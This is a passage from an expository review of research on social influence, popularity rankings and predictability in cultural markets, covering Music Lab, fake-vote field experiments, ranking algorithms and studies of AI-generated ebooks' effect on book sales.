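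The new participants had different tastes, and the correlation between the two audiences' independent choices was only 0.37. They were also harder to please, downloading 17% of the songs they played, compared with 40% in the earlier sorted-list experiment. "Life's Mystery" suited them better, coming fifth in one world and sixth in the other.

Success was again more unequal and less predictable in the worlds with counts than in the independent world. But it seemed easier to predict than with the teenagers, and knowing the independent shares reduced the forecasting error by 38% instead of 16%. Salganik and Watts suspect this was because the new participants each listened to about twice as many songs, so good songs were less likely to go unnoticed. The experiment cannot confirm this explanation, because it had only two worlds to compare and its audience differed from the teenagers in several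 other ways.

A song's success with one audience barely predicted its success with the other. Forecasting a song's share among the teenagers from its share in one of the new worlds reduced the error by 2%. Forecasting in the opposite direction was slightly worse than guessing that all songs would do equally well. The audiences' different tastes explain only part of this failure, because the other audience's independent choices were a better basis for forecasts than its charts. A publisher who buys the rights to a foreign bestseller faces a similar problem, because the sales figures reflect both the first audience's tastes and luck in that market.

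### Influence on what people try

Music Lab participants chose a song from the menu, listened to it, and then decided whether to download it. *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (Epstein, Groh and colleagues, 2021) reviews this research and reports a later finding by Krumme and colleagues that the counts influenced which songs people chose, but not whether they downloaded a song once they were listening to it. This fits the cumulative advantage formula, which multiplies quality by a term for popularity. Popularity determines how many people try a song, so the number who keep it depends on both its popularity and its quality.

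If people use the counts to narrow down their choice, the effect should disappear when they can try everything. Antenore and colleagues ran a similar experiment with only ten songs and found no evidence of social influence. Epstein and colleagues attribute this to the short list, since participants had time to hear every song and didn't need the counts. The participants were also in a laboratory with an experimenter present, and probably paid more attention than people browsing at home.

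Another criticism concerns the sorted list, where the most popular song was also at the top of the page. People tend to click on whatever comes first, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the counts from the effect of position. A later experiment by Hogg and Lerman estimated that position had twice the effect of social influence. The criticism does not apply to the grid, where the order was random and the counts still increased both inequality and unpredictability. *On the Optimality and Predictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* (2015) uses a mathematical model to argue that social influence need not make a market unpredictable if the store ranks songs by quality.

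Epstein and colleagues ran a version with pictures of imaginary animals, which an AI system made by blending real species. They set up 16 worlds, and in half of them users saw vote counts and larger pictures of the popular animals. Users kept adding new animals, and each person could vote on 60 at a time, half of them the most popular and half the most recent. Showing votes raised the Gini coefficient by about 0.08, from about 0.62, and increased the average difference in an animal's vote share between worlds from 1.6 to 2.6 percentage points.

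The evidence on unpredictability is weaker than the evidence on inequality. Only 549 people voted, about half the planned number, and the researchers changed their measure of unpredictability after seeing how the votes were spread. They also counted every pair of worlds as a separate observation, although the six pairs in each condition came from only four worlds.

The experiment showed a possible benefit of unpredictability. Most worlds settled on animals with a head, eyes and a nose, but a few of those with visible votes came to favour eyeless underwater creatures. Worlds with visible votes also each had more variety among the animals that won votes. If tastes differ and there is no correct answer, markets that develop in different directions may together cover more of the possibilities.

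Hashemi and colleagues used LLMs as the audience. They generated 48 new songs with the AI music program Suno and gave 13 models the titles and lyrics, without the sound. Each simulated listener picked four titles, read the lyrics and decided which songs to recommend. When the models could see earlier recommendations, all 13 produced less predictable results than people had if the list was randomly ordered, and ten did if it was sorted. The models' later recommendations did not reliably move back towards the independent ranking, whereas human downloads had.

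The comparison with people is rough, because they heard different songs and chose how many to play. More capable models also tended to follow the crowd less, so newer ones may do better. As with people, trying more songs helped. The simulated listeners' collective choices became more predictable when they could read the lyrics of 12 songs instead of four.

### Forecasting success on Twitter

Researchers have tested how predictable success is outside the laboratory. In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) tried to predict how often people would repost messages on Twitter. They used 852 million messages from February 2015 that linked to popular English-language websites, fitting their models to the first three weeks and testing them on the last week.

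The measure of accuracy was R², the share of the variation in reposts that a model explains. With information about the content, such as its topic and source website, R² stayed well below 0.05, even when the model included how widely earlier messages with the same link had spread. Basic facts about the person posting, such as the number of followers, raised it to nearly 0.2. Adding that person's past success raised it to 0.42, or 0.48 for a smaller set of messages with complete information, which still left more than half of the variation unexplained.

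This does not show that quality hardly matters on Twitter, because nobody rated the articles or videos independently, and a topic label is a poor measure of an article's quality. Some of the unexplained variation could also come from factors the researchers had no data on. They doubt more data would help much, because a single measure, the poster's past success, did almost as well as all the others combined.

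Martin and colleagues simulated messages spreading through a network of 7 million people to find out how much would remain unpredictable even with perfect information. They defined a message's quality as the average number of new people each recipient passed it on to. They ran each combination of quality and first poster 1,000 times, so any variation among those runs was due to luck alone.

When all messages had the same quality, set to match the average spread on Twitter, R² was about 0.93. When quality varied by 15% around an average of 0.2, R² fell to 0.60, so 40% of the variation remained unexplained even for a forecaster who knew each message's exact quality and first poster. The researchers suggest that this is because better messages can spread much further, but how far each one gets depends more on chance.

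Errors in judging quality made the forecasts even worse. In a simulation with a higher average quality of 0.3, R² fell from 0.8 to below 0.6 as the typical error rose from 20% to 30%. The exact limits depend on a simplified model of how messages spread, and R² is sensitive to a few very large successes.

The figure of 0.93 also shows that predictable success is not necessarily deserved. All the messages in that simulation were equally good, so the forecasts were accurate only because they accounted for who posted first. A market where established names reliably win could be just as predictable and just as uninformative about quality. Music Lab avoided this problem by choosing bands without a following and starting every count at zero.

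A product's success is much easier to forecast once it has early sales. *Predictability and Prediction for an Experimental Cultural Market* (2009) describes algorithms that identify Music Lab's eventual winners very early in a market's development. A store could use this method to promote rising songs and be right about most of them. However, Martin and colleagues point out that such forecasts work because of cumulative advantage, so they don't show whether the product is any good.

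### From 48 songs to 50,000

Salganik and colleagues used 48 songs because that was the most that would fit legibly on a screen. They expected a longer list to increase both inequality and unpredictability. Later evidence supports this, since the effect was absent with ten songs and unpredictability was lower when listeners, human or simulated, tried more of the songs on the list. But all of these comparisons involve short lists, and nobody has run the experiment with tens of thousands of songs.

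Participants in each sorted world played songs about 2,500 times in total, an average of 53 plays per song on the menu. If the menu had 50,000 songs and the number of plays stayed the same, at most one song in twenty would be heard even once. Keeping the average at 53 plays would require about 750,000 participants in each world instead of 700.

The finding that the best songs rarely did poorly should therefore weaken most. It depended on enough people trying each good song. In a catalogue where most songs have no listeners, an excellent song can fail because nobody plays it. Self-correction should weaken for the same reason, especially if new songs keep drawing listeners away before enough people have tried the older ones.

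The finding that the worst songs rarely did well should hold up better. Early luck can lead people to play a bad song, but they still have to like it enough to download it. In a large catalogue, ranking may therefore be much better at stopping bad songs than at finding good ones.

Listeners could do well even if most good songs failed. If the 50,000 songs had the same mix of quality as the original 48, about 1,000 would be as good as the best song in Music Lab. A chart of 48 could contain only songs that good and still leave out more than 950 others. The experiments measured how well individual songs did, which matters most to the musicians, but did not measure how good a selection each listener ended up with.

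Salganik and colleagues suspected that if songs were closer in quality, their success would be more equal but less predictable. Adding many competent, similar AI-generated songs might have this effect, although picking the wrong song would then matter less. Adding many bad songs would instead use up a lot of listeners' plays, because people can tell little about a song's quality from its title.

Music Lab largely avoided bad recordings. Its songs came from PureVolume, a website with about 42,000 bands, many of whose recordings had very poor sound quality. The researchers drew only from the roughly 1,000 bands that paid about $10 a month for extra features, removed the better-known ones, and asked the rest for a song of their choice. The 48 songs had therefore passed through a modest filter of money and effort before the experiment began, and none were made by AI.

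To keep the download counts accurate, the researchers also let each person add only one download to a song's count. They excluded data from anyone who had heard about the experiment from a band, and asked two bands that had linked to it from their websites to remove the links. Salganik and Watts later studied the effects of false counts by inverting the popularity ranking themselves. In a commercial store, an early lead is worth money, so sellers have a reason to fake one. A bot can download a song without listening to it, and listening was the step where quality made a difference in Music Lab. A bad song could therefore keep its lead for as long as bots kept downloading it.

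## Experiments that changed early success or the ranking rule

In Music Lab's first experiments, songs gained their early leads by chance. In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), a study with 12,207 participants, Salganik and Watts created false leads. They let download counts build up without interference, then inverted them in two new worlds, so that the most popular song swapped counts with the least popular, the second most popular with the second least popular, and so on. Another world kept the true counts for comparison. Quality again meant a song's popularity among independent listeners.

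For most songs, the false popularity became real, because people tried the songs that seemed popular. Only the very best songs recovered, and only in the long run. Popularity matched quality less closely in the inverted worlds, and people there downloaded fewer songs in total.

The cumulative advantage formula may explain why so few songs recovered. Suppose a good song has 10 downloads, a worse one has 100, and each gains downloads in proportion to its quality multiplied by its count. If the good song is twice as good, it catches up when each has about 1,000 downloads. If it is 50% better, it catches up at 10,000 downloads each, and if it is only 20% better, at 10 million. These figures omit the constant a, which represents attention that does not depend on past success. When a is 100, the song that is 20% better catches up at about 3,900 downloads each.

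*Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes another route to recovery. Some people resist the popular choice and pick the better option, which makes it more popular and gives later people a reason to pick it too. They can pick the better option only if they come across it, which is much less likely in a large catalogue.

### A false first vote

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, made a much smaller change on a working website that collected news stories and let users vote comments up or down. Over five months, the researchers gave 4,049 randomly chosen comments a false up-vote and 1,942 a false down-vote as soon as they appeared, and left 95,290 alone, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Shows How Reddit Users Are Like Sheep*. Nobody scored the comments for quality, but random selection made the three groups equally good on average.

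The next person to see a comment with a false up-vote was 32% more likely to vote it up, and its final score was 25% higher on average. The false down-votes had no lasting effect. They attracted more down-votes but, according to *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media*, even more up-votes, so these comments ended with slightly higher scores than the untouched ones, though the difference could easily have been chance.

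A false vote could raise scores by changing people's opinions or by attracting voters who were already more generous. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, writes that the team found little evidence of the second effect. The false votes attracted more voters, but they also changed how often the same kinds of people upvoted.

MIT News' *how online ratings affect your judgment* reports that false up-votes had a snowball effect on comments about politics, business, and culture and society, but not on those about economics or IT. In the same article, Duncan Watts asks whether people corrected down-votes only because the site's users were generally positive.

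A later experiment on Reddit, a much larger site of the same kind, partly supports that doubt. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016) found that a random up-vote raised the final score of posts by 11% but had no effect on comments. A random down-vote lowered the score of posts by 5% and of comments by 37%, so Reddit's users did not make up for it. Reddit also uses votes to rank posts and comments, so a down-voted comment may have had fewer readers who could offset the down-vote.

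The up-vote also made a post on Reddit about 25% more likely to reach a score of 2,000, so a single fake vote can help make a post popular.

### Random gifts on four platforms

Arnout van de Rijt and three colleagues gave arbitrary successes to people on four websites in 2014. Healy (2014), in *success breeds success up to a point*, quotes their paper at length. They donated to 100 of 200 new projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter and signed 100 of 200 new petitions on Change.org. On Epinions, which paid people for product reviews, they chose 305 reviews that they considered very helpful and rated a random subset of them as such. On Wikipedia, they gave awards to some of 521 highly productive editors. *Success really does breed success, unique online experiments find* (2014) gives the share in each group that went on to further success:

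| Platform | Gift | Later success | Without gift | With gift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kickstarter | Donation | Another donation | 39% | 70% |
| Epinions | "Very helpful" rating | Rated "very helpful" after two weeks | 77% | 90% |
| Wikipedia | Award | Another award | 31% | 40% |
| Change.org | 12 signatures | Another signature | 52% | 66% |

The gift made the most difference on Kickstarter, where it raised the average number of later donations from 1.11 to 2.49. The researchers then tested whether larger gifts had a larger effect. Without a gift, 32% of projects attracted a donation. With one donor, who gave 1% of the project's goal, 74% did, and with four such donors, 87% did. The first donor added 42 percentage points, and the next three together added 13, an increase small enough to be due to chance.

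The effect on petitions was much weaker than the table suggests. Petitions that received 12 signatures later collected an average of 2.32 more, against 1.74 for the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. Van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues (2016), in *Success-Breeds-Success in Collective Political Behavior*, repeated the test with 400 petitions of their own, all asking American states to raise taxes on the rich, and gave each one 5, 23, 41 or 59 signatures at the start.

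Some strangers signed hundreds of these petitions, probably without weighing each one, so the researchers also did a count that included only people who had signed a single petition. By that count, petitions with five initial signatures attracted an average of 0.47 further signatures, and those with 59 attracted 0.81. It took about 150 initial signatures to produce one extra signature.

None of the gifts in the 2016 experiment was large enough to put a petition on the site's home page or its list of popular petitions. The experiment therefore measured only the effect of seeing a larger number beside a petition, and that effect was tiny. A count may have a much larger effect when it also determines how many people see the item. People may also have firmer views on taxes than on an unfamiliar product.

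In all these experiments, the recipients were no better on average than those who received nothing, so merit does not explain the later gap between them. The Kickstarter results suggest that the gap comes mostly from the difference between having no early success and having a little, and a surge in supply leaves more items with none. The researchers also warned that businesses might sell early endorsements, but expected these to help less when a campaign already had some support.

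### Ranking by response

A store that sorts by popularity ranks songs by number of downloads, regardless of how many people tried each one. It could instead rank them by the share of listeners who went on to download the song. Suppose song A has 100 downloads from 1,000 listeners and song B has 30 from 60. A is more popular, but B would rank higher by share because half of its listeners downloaded it, compared with a tenth of A's.

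Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues (2015), in *The Benefits of Social Influence in Optimized Cultural Markets*, designed a ranking that uses this difference. They started from a model that Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, had fitted to Music Lab's data. In the model, the chance that the next person plays song i is proportional to

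vᵢ(αAᵢ + Dᵢ)

where vᵢ is the visibility of the song's place in the list, Aᵢ is how attractive its title and band name are, Dᵢ is its number of downloads, and α sets how much titles count compared with downloads. Having played the song, the person downloads it with probability qᵢ, which is the measure of quality here.

The algorithm chooses the order that should produce the most downloads from the next person. In a store with only songs A and B, where first place is twice as visible as second and titles have no effect, putting A first produces 0.15 downloads per play and putting B first produces 0.25. The algorithm can therefore rank B above A long before B has more total downloads.

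Abeliuk and colleagues tested the algorithm on 50 invented songs in 400 simulations of 20,000 plays each. The algorithm produced substantially more downloads than ranking by popularity. It made success more unequal but also far more predictable, because the best song was the most downloaded in every simulation, with about ten times as many downloads as any other. Under popularity ranking, the best song sometimes got very few downloads.

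In a harder test, the best songs had the least attractive titles. The algorithm could no longer identify the best song every time, but the winner was always one of the best four. The researchers also proved that, in their model, this ranking with visible download counts produces more downloads on average than any ranking that hides the counts. Once good songs are near the top, still more people choose them because of the counts.

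The proof assumes the store already knows how good each song is, how visible each place in the list is, and how attractive each title is. In the simulations, the algorithm began with ten test plays of each song and improved its estimates as downloads came in. The simulated listeners also followed the algorithm's assumptions exactly, which real customers would not.

Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues (2017), in *Taming the Unpredictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence*, tried a simpler version with 1,621 real people, who chose from ten science stories. Each person read one story and decided whether to recommend it. Quality was the share of a story's readers who recommended it, and the quality ranking sorted by this share alone. There were four ways of presenting the stories, with four separate worlds of about 100 people for each:

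| Order of stories | Popularity shown | Top story's share of recommendations | Inequality (G) |
|---|---|---|---|
| By popularity | Yes | 50% | 0.57 |
| By quality | Yes | 35% | 0.52 |
| By quality | No | 27% | 0.45 |
| Random | No | 19% | 0.35 |

Under popularity ranking, a different story won in each of the four worlds, and two of the winners were of low quality. Under quality ranking with popularity shown, two stories of about equal quality shared the four wins, and market shares varied less between worlds than under popularity ranking.

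The statistical evidence for that last result is weaker than it looks, because the researchers treated pairs of worlds as independent, as was done in the experiment with imaginary animals. They also acknowledge that they had too few worlds to tell whether showing popularity made the quality ranking less predictable.

The quality ranking also had the advantage of pooling responses from every world, while a store has only one history from which to estimate quality. Because there were only ten stories, each soon had enough readers for a usable estimate. A store with thousands of new items first has to find someone to try each of them.

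### The cost of trying new items

*Exploration* means deliberately showing untested items to some customers to find out how good they are. Most untested items are worse than the proven ones these customers would otherwise have seen, but everyone who comes later benefits from the results.

Suppose customers of a music store play songs a million times a month. They download a good song half the times they play it and an ordinary song a tenth of the time. The store already knows enough good songs to fill everyone's time, so without exploration it would produce 500,000 downloads. Of the new songs, 2% are good. An average test play therefore produces 0.108 downloads instead of 0.5, a loss of about 0.39. If every new song gets ten test plays, as in the simulations by Abeliuk and colleagues, the cost grows in step with the number of new songs:

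| New songs a month | Test plays | Share of all plays | Downloads lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 1% | 0.8% |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 10% | 8% |
| 50,000 | 500,000 | 50% | 39% |
| 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 100% | 78% |

The store can save plays by giving up early on songs that do badly. It might play each of 50,000 new songs twice and continue to ten plays only for those with at least one download. That takes about 180,000 plays instead of 500,000, but it drops a quarter of the good songs after the first two plays. The store could also predict quality from the recordings and test only the most promising songs. This saves plays only if the predictions are good, and a system that favoured AI-made material would test the wrong songs.

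The store can keep the amount of testing fixed by testing a random sample. If it tests 1,000 of its 50,000 new songs, the sample should include 20 good ones, as many as when there were only 1,000 new songs. Listeners lose nothing, but each good song's chance of being tested has fallen from 100% to 2%.

If all the added songs are ordinary, however, only 20 of the 50,000 are good, and a random sample of 1,000 would usually contain none of them. The store would need 25,000 test plays, on average, for each good song in the test, up from 500.

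An ordinary trial that compares customers who see untested items with customers who don't can make exploration look worse than it is. Only the first group gets worse recommendations during testing, but both groups benefit once the store starts recommending the good items it has found. To measure the full benefit, a store would have to divide its items as well as its customers, so that each group benefited only from its own discoveries.

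Extra exposure can matter a great deal to the people who made the work. *Social media promotion improves job market outcomes* reports a field experiment from the 2022–2023 hiring season for academic economists, in which a Twitter account with more than 2,000 followers promoted the research papers of randomly chosen candidates. The promotion helped those candidates on the job market. But jobs are limited, so some of their gain may have come at the expense of other candidates, and the result does not establish that employers found better candidates.

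### How much comes from the list

Music Lab's sorted list combined the effects of visible counts and position. In *Disentangling the Effects of Social Signals*, Hogg and Lerman (2014) set out to separate them by asking paid online workers to recommend science stories from a list of 100. Only some workers saw how many votes each story had. Hogg and Lerman defined a story's quality as the estimated chance that someone who had read its title and summary would vote for it when no vote counts were visible.

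The researchers first showed the stories in random order without vote counts, to estimate how much attention each position in the list received. A story at the top got about five times as much as one in the middle. They then compared the top and bottom quarters for position, story quality and vote count. The best positions brought about four times as many votes as the worst, the best stories about three times as many, and the highest vote counts about twice as many. Few stories had very high vote counts, so the estimate for their effect is the least certain.

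The order of the list also had more effect on whether the best stories won. One group saw the stories in a fixed order. For another, each new vote moved a story to the top. The validity of the final vote totals, meaning their correlation with quality, was:

| Order of stories | Votes hidden | Votes shown |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Most recent vote first | 0.77 | 0.79 |

Changing the order raised validity by 0.32 when votes were hidden and by 0.45 when they were visible. Showing the votes changed validity by at most 0.11, which could have been chance. People who saw votes also finished about 20% sooner, so the vote counts saved them effort without clearly making the outcome worse.

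The better order still depended on other people's choices, since a vote sent a story to the top, but the story stayed there only until another received a vote. Under popularity ranking, by contrast, a story with an early lead can keep the top place for as long as the lead lasts. Other people's choices can therefore help good items surface if different items keep reaching the top.

In Hogg and Lerman's experiment, visible votes changed workers' opinions as well as their attention. When votes were visible, 66% of openings of a full story led to a recommendation, compared with 50% when they were not. If that happened in a store, an early lead would inflate a song's apparent quality, and ranking by response would reward the song for that lead. In the 2017 experiment by Abeliuk and colleagues, however, neither a story's position nor the display of popularity had a detectable effect on whether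 its readers recommended it. Hogg and Lerman's workers were judging what others might find interesting, which may have made them pay more attention to votes.

In these experiments, the order of the list caused more of the failure to surface quality than social influence did, since changing the order improved validity far more than hiding the counts did. Social influence also had its own effect, since Music Lab's counts made success less predictable even in a randomly ordered grid. The two effects can't be divided into fixed shares, because in a store that ranks by popularity, each choice influenced by a count also affects the list the next customer sees.

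The list should matter even more in a large store, where most items are too far down for anyone to see their counts. A better ranking rule can stop an early lead from becoming permanent, but only if people try the new items, and a surge in supply leaves fewer trials for each one.

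## Recorded music after digitisation and books after language models

The number of new releases roughly tripled in recorded music between 2000 and 2008, and in ebooks on Amazon between 2022 and late 2025. The economist Joel Waldfogel studied both markets, with a different co-author each time but a similar method. Unless otherwise stated, quality in this section means how much people used an item, inferred from sales for songs and from the number of reader ratings for books.

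### The songs that labels would have turned down

Costs fell so far that releases of recorded music grew even as worldwide revenue from it collapsed. *Quality Predictability and the Welfare Benefits from New Products* (Aguiar and Waldfogel, 2018) estimates what listeners gained from the extra music by comparing the songs on sale in 2011 with a smaller catalogue that had only a third of that year's new releases. The estimate depends on which third the record labels would have released if costs had stayed high.

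Open entry adds less when gatekeepers are better at predicting success, as with the publishers choosing among 1,000 manuscripts. Aguiar and Waldfogel assumed that labels could predict success only in part. They used sales of digital singles in the US, Canada and 15 European countries to forecast each song's appeal from facts available before its release, such as the artist's past sales, genre and record label. Forecasts based on patterns from 2010 explained 32% of the variation in appeal among new American releases in 2011. The researchers then removed the two-thirds of songs with the weakest forecasts, about 90,000, and used the songs' actual sales to calculate the loss to listeners.

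Removing the songs with the weakest sales forecasts would have cost American listeners about $10.1 million in 2011 in *consumer surplus*, the value that buyers get from a product beyond the price they pay. Some of those songs had become hits, so the loss is 20 times as large as it would have been from removing the songs with the lowest actual sales, which labels with perfect judgement would have turned down. Both sums are tiny in a $7 billion market, partly because listeners would still have had more than two million other songs. Counting the extra songs from every year since 2000 raises listeners' gain from them in 2011 to roughly $43 million.

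The factor of 20 hardly changes under different assumptions about how readily listeners swap one song for another, but it falls to about 8 if the forecasts explain 43% of the variation instead of 32%. Labels can hear a song before they release it. The statistical model lacks that information, although knowing which label signed an artist captures some of the label's judgement.

The calculation counts only songs that listeners found. Aguiar and Waldfogel argue that discovery kept working, citing the growing share of bestsellers from new artists and independent labels. In the 2016 version of the paper, they suggest that discovery also became more efficient. A radio station tries out a new song on thousands of listeners, while Pandora or Spotify can try it on a few people who like similar music.

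A growing share of bestsellers shows that unknown artists could break through, but not how many good ones failed to. In *Copyright Protection, Technological Change, and the Quality of New Products*, Waldfogel (2012) used an index built from critics' retrospective lists, which does not depend on sales. Aguiar and Waldfogel cite that study as arguing that the quality of new music rose after file-sharing began. But critics can list only music they have heard, so their lists also miss songs that nobody noticed.

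### Sampling ten million ebooks

Because LLMs may affect the quality of new books as well as their number, Reimers and Waldfogel had to measure both.

The researchers searched Amazon for new English-language ebooks in 30 categories for each month from 2020 to 2025, and found about ten million. Monthly releases rose from about 100,000 to over 300,000. From the busiest month of 2022 to the busiest month of 2025, releases grew ninefold in travel but only 1.3-fold in literature and fiction. Up to 2024, copyright registrations and ISBNs, the standard numbers publishers obtain for their books, did not rise similarly, so most of the surge took place outside traditional publishing.

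The researchers collected 160 books per category and month from random pages of search results, 331,360 in total, and weighted them to represent all ten million. They recorded each book's number of ratings, average star rating and Amazon sales rank in early 2026.

A book from 2020 has had longer to collect ratings than one from 2025. To make them comparable, the researchers counted ratings in February and April 2026, worked out how fast books of each age were gaining them, and projected every book's total to six years after release. For recent books, this assumes that AI-assisted titles will keep attracting readers at the same pace as older books, nearly all written without AI.

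### Lower averages and better lower ranks

Reimers and Waldfogel first looked for effects of the surge without separating AI books from human-written ones. They compared books by month of release and found that average ratings fell after 2022. A change in readers' habits could have caused the drop, so they also compared the fastest-growing categories with the rest. Finally, they related ratings to the exact number of releases in each category and month.

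In all three approaches, quality fell on average and at any given percentile, but rose at a given rank. In the third approach, a doubling of releases was associated with a 35% fall in average ratings.

The top 200 books in each category and month did not detectably improve, but beyond rank 600, a doubling of releases was associated with more than twice as many ratings at the same rank. The monthly top 200s in 30 categories add up to as many as 72,000 books a year, so the gains went to readers who look well beyond the leading titles.

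The sample provides little information about the very top books, because in a category with 10,000 releases a month, a random sample of 160 would contain about three of the top 200 and probably none of the top ten.

### Books with and without AI

The researchers then ran 1,000-word previews of 48,193 books through Pangram, a commercial AI detector, and counted a book as AI unless the detector classified the whole preview as human-written. The AI share of new releases was close to zero until 2022, reached 30% during 2023 and 45% during 2024, and passed 60% during 2025. These figures are close to what the share would be if AI accounted for all the growth in releases since 2022, which suggests the detector was fairly accurate.

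AI books received 61% fewer ratings than human-written books from the same category and month. Human-written books received about as many ratings as before, so the overall average fell because AI books made up a growing share of the total.

To value the AI books, Reimers and Waldfogel used a *nested logit*, a version of the plain logit in which books compete more closely with one another than with other ways of spending time and money. Consumer surplus is proportional to

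ln[1 + (Σe^(δ/(1−σ)))^(1−σ)]

where δ is again the quality of each book and σ, between 0 and 1, sets how interchangeable books are. When σ is 0, this is the plain logit, and doubling the number of equally good books doubles the term added to 1. With the value the researchers preferred, 0.443, doubling the number of books raises that term by only 47%.

They compared the surplus from each year's new books with the surplus from the human-written ones alone. AI books added 0.4% to the surplus in 2023, 3.3% in 2024 and 7.2% in 2025. With other values of σ, the 2025 gain ranges from 3.2% to 9.8%. More than half of the three million books released in 2025 contained AI-generated material, so the average AI book added far less than the average human-written one.

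The gain depends on the growth in releases. NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026) reports another calculation by Reimers and Waldfogel, which compares all books from before and after LLMs arrived. If the number of releases had stayed the same while average quality fell as it did, surplus would have dropped by 13%. With the actual growth, surplus rose by about 5%.

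### Who uses AI

AI books could attract fewer readers because AI makes books worse or because less successful authors use it. To separate these explanations, Reimers and Waldfogel collected all 479,650 books released since 2008 in eight narrow categories, including fantasy, economics and US travel. They then ran the detector on 9,120 recent books by about 6,000 authors.

More than 40% of the books by authors who had first published after 2022 contained AI, compared with about 10% for earlier authors. Among those earlier authors, the less successful were more likely to use it. The researchers could also compare AI and non-AI books by the same person:

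| Year of release | Shortfall in ratings of AI books, all authors | Shortfall, same author |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 89% | 35% |
| 2024 | 84% | 30% |
| 2025 | 78% | 29% |

Most of the gap therefore comes from differences in who uses AI. Reimers and Waldfogel attribute the narrowing in the last column to better technology, but the change between 2023 and 2025 is smaller than the standard error of either figure, so it may be due to chance. The narrowing among all authors is much clearer, and could reflect better writers starting to use AI.

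In the same data, authors who had first published between 2010 and 2022 kept a steady output until mid-2023 and published more from 2024, after allowing for the way output usually changes over a career. The surge therefore did not displace these established authors in the sense of reducing their output. However, some of their extra books may be AI-assisted, and the number of books they published does not measure their earnings.

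### Good books that nobody opened

The 61% gap in ratings between AI and human-written books could have several causes, which cannot be distinguished from ratings alone. People may come across both kinds equally often but choose to read AI books only 39% as often. They may find both equally appealing but come across AI books only 39% as often. Or they may come across AI books about 62% as often and, when they do, choose to read them about 62% as often, since 62% of 62% is about 39%.

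In one of several checks, Reimers and Waldfogel compared books' ratings with sales estimates from 2017 to 2022. The correlation between a book's ratings and its sales (both on a logarithmic scale) was nearly 0.4 a month after release and 0.6 after seven months. The estimates covered only the top few hundred thousand titles on any given day, so the check could not include obscure books.

Readers of AI books might also be less likely to leave ratings, so the researchers checked sales ranks. Among books with recent sales, the typical AI book's rank number was 35% higher (worse) than a comparable human-written book's. When the researchers included books without recent sales, it was more than twice as high. These two checks support using ratings to measure sales, but they don't show how well sales measure quality.

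Star ratings are more informative because they come mostly from people who have tried the book. AI books averaged 0.2 stars less than human-written books from the same category and month. But about half the books in the main sample had no ratings at all, and people who choose an AI book may judge it by different standards.

Comparing books by the same author also helps, since they share a name and much of the same following. The remaining gap of about 30% therefore reflects a difference in appeal more closely than the raw gap does, although authors may put less into promoting a book that took them little effort.

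Together, the checks make it likely that AI books were worse on average, but they don't measure how many good books went unread, with or without AI. The lack of improvement in the top 200 therefore has at least two possible explanations. In *The Economics of Book Slop*, an episode of the podcast Justified Posteriors, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin suggest that AI may make it easier to write a good-enough book while producing fewer outstanding ones, because the books are more alike. It is also possible that some AI-assisted books were outstanding but missed the top 200 because their authors, many of them beginners, had no existing audience.

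In a direct test, independent readers would judge a random sample of books with no ratings, much as listeners in Music Lab's independent world judged songs. None of the studies of books and images described here, including Reimers and Waldfogel's, did this. AI books began to appear at higher levels of usage in 2025, which is some evidence that new books could still break through.

### Sales and earnings in genre fiction

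Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) used actual sales data in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*. A major publisher gave them daily Amazon sales for 14,419 genre-fiction ebooks released between January 2023 and March 2026, nearly all of them self-published. They excluded titles with almost no sales. They ran the detector on each book's full text instead of a preview, and classed a book as having substantial AI text if the detector flagged more than 25% of its passages.

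These books made up 20% of titles but only 12% of sales in their first 90 days, including pre-orders. Among the top 5% of sellers, their share was 10%. Their share of sales was growing, however, and by mid-2026 they accounted for about a fifth of all current sales in the sample. When the researchers ranked the sampled books in each genre, substantial-AI titles made up 31% of the newcomers to the top 25 at the end of the period, up from almost none. Eight such titles under one author name brought in $1.7 million within a year. Readers were evidently finding some of these books, though none of the books disclosed whether they contained AI text.

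Between early 2023 and early 2026, the number of books with sales in a given quarter grew 19-fold, while revenue grew ninefold. These figures partly reflect the sample, which has no books from before 2023. The first quarter therefore includes only new books, while the last includes books up to three years old. Because books tend to sell fastest soon after release, revenue per book would have fallen even without AI.

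Chakrabarty and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing each book's revenue over its first 90 days. Revenue per selling book rose in 2024, but for 2025 releases it was lower than for 2023 releases in six of the eight genres. For books with no AI text, it fell in seven of the eight. The exception was the fantasy, supernatural and horror genre, where it rose by 35% and AI had spread later and less than in any other genre.

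The researchers call this *dilution*, meaning that each book earns less as substitutes crowd the market. The fall among books without AI text rules out the explanation that weak AI books merely dragged down the average, but it does not establish that AI caused the fall. A single exception among eight genres is weak evidence, since fantasy could have been doing well for other reasons, and revenue per book would also fall if more beginners were publishing without AI.

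Different averaging methods may explain why this result seems to conflict with the steady ratings that Reimers and Waldfogel found for human-written books. Chakrabarty and colleagues divide total revenue by the number of books, so bestsellers count heavily. Reimers and Waldfogel average the logarithms of ratings, which reflects the typical book. Suppose nine books earn $100 each and a tenth earns $10,000. If the tenth falls to $5,000, the ordinary average drops by 46%, but the average based on logarithms drops by only 7%. The results could both be true if the losses fell mainly on successful authors. The studies also cover different genres, and a preview can miss AI text that begins after the first thousand words.

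The dispute affects the estimated gain to readers. The nested logit already accounts for people who pick an AI book instead of a human-written one. But if AI books kept people from noticing human-written books, the ratings of human-written books understate how many readers they would have had without AI, and the 7% estimate is too high. Chakrabarty and colleagues think readers may benefit from more variety and lower prices, but don't reach a conclusion about the overall effect.

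### Stock images

Neither book study had a comparable market closed to AI-generated work. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, found one on a large platform for stock images, the ready-made pictures that businesses and journalists license. In December 2022, the platform began accepting AI-generated images if artists labelled them, but it continued to ban them in content featuring real brands because of copyright concerns.

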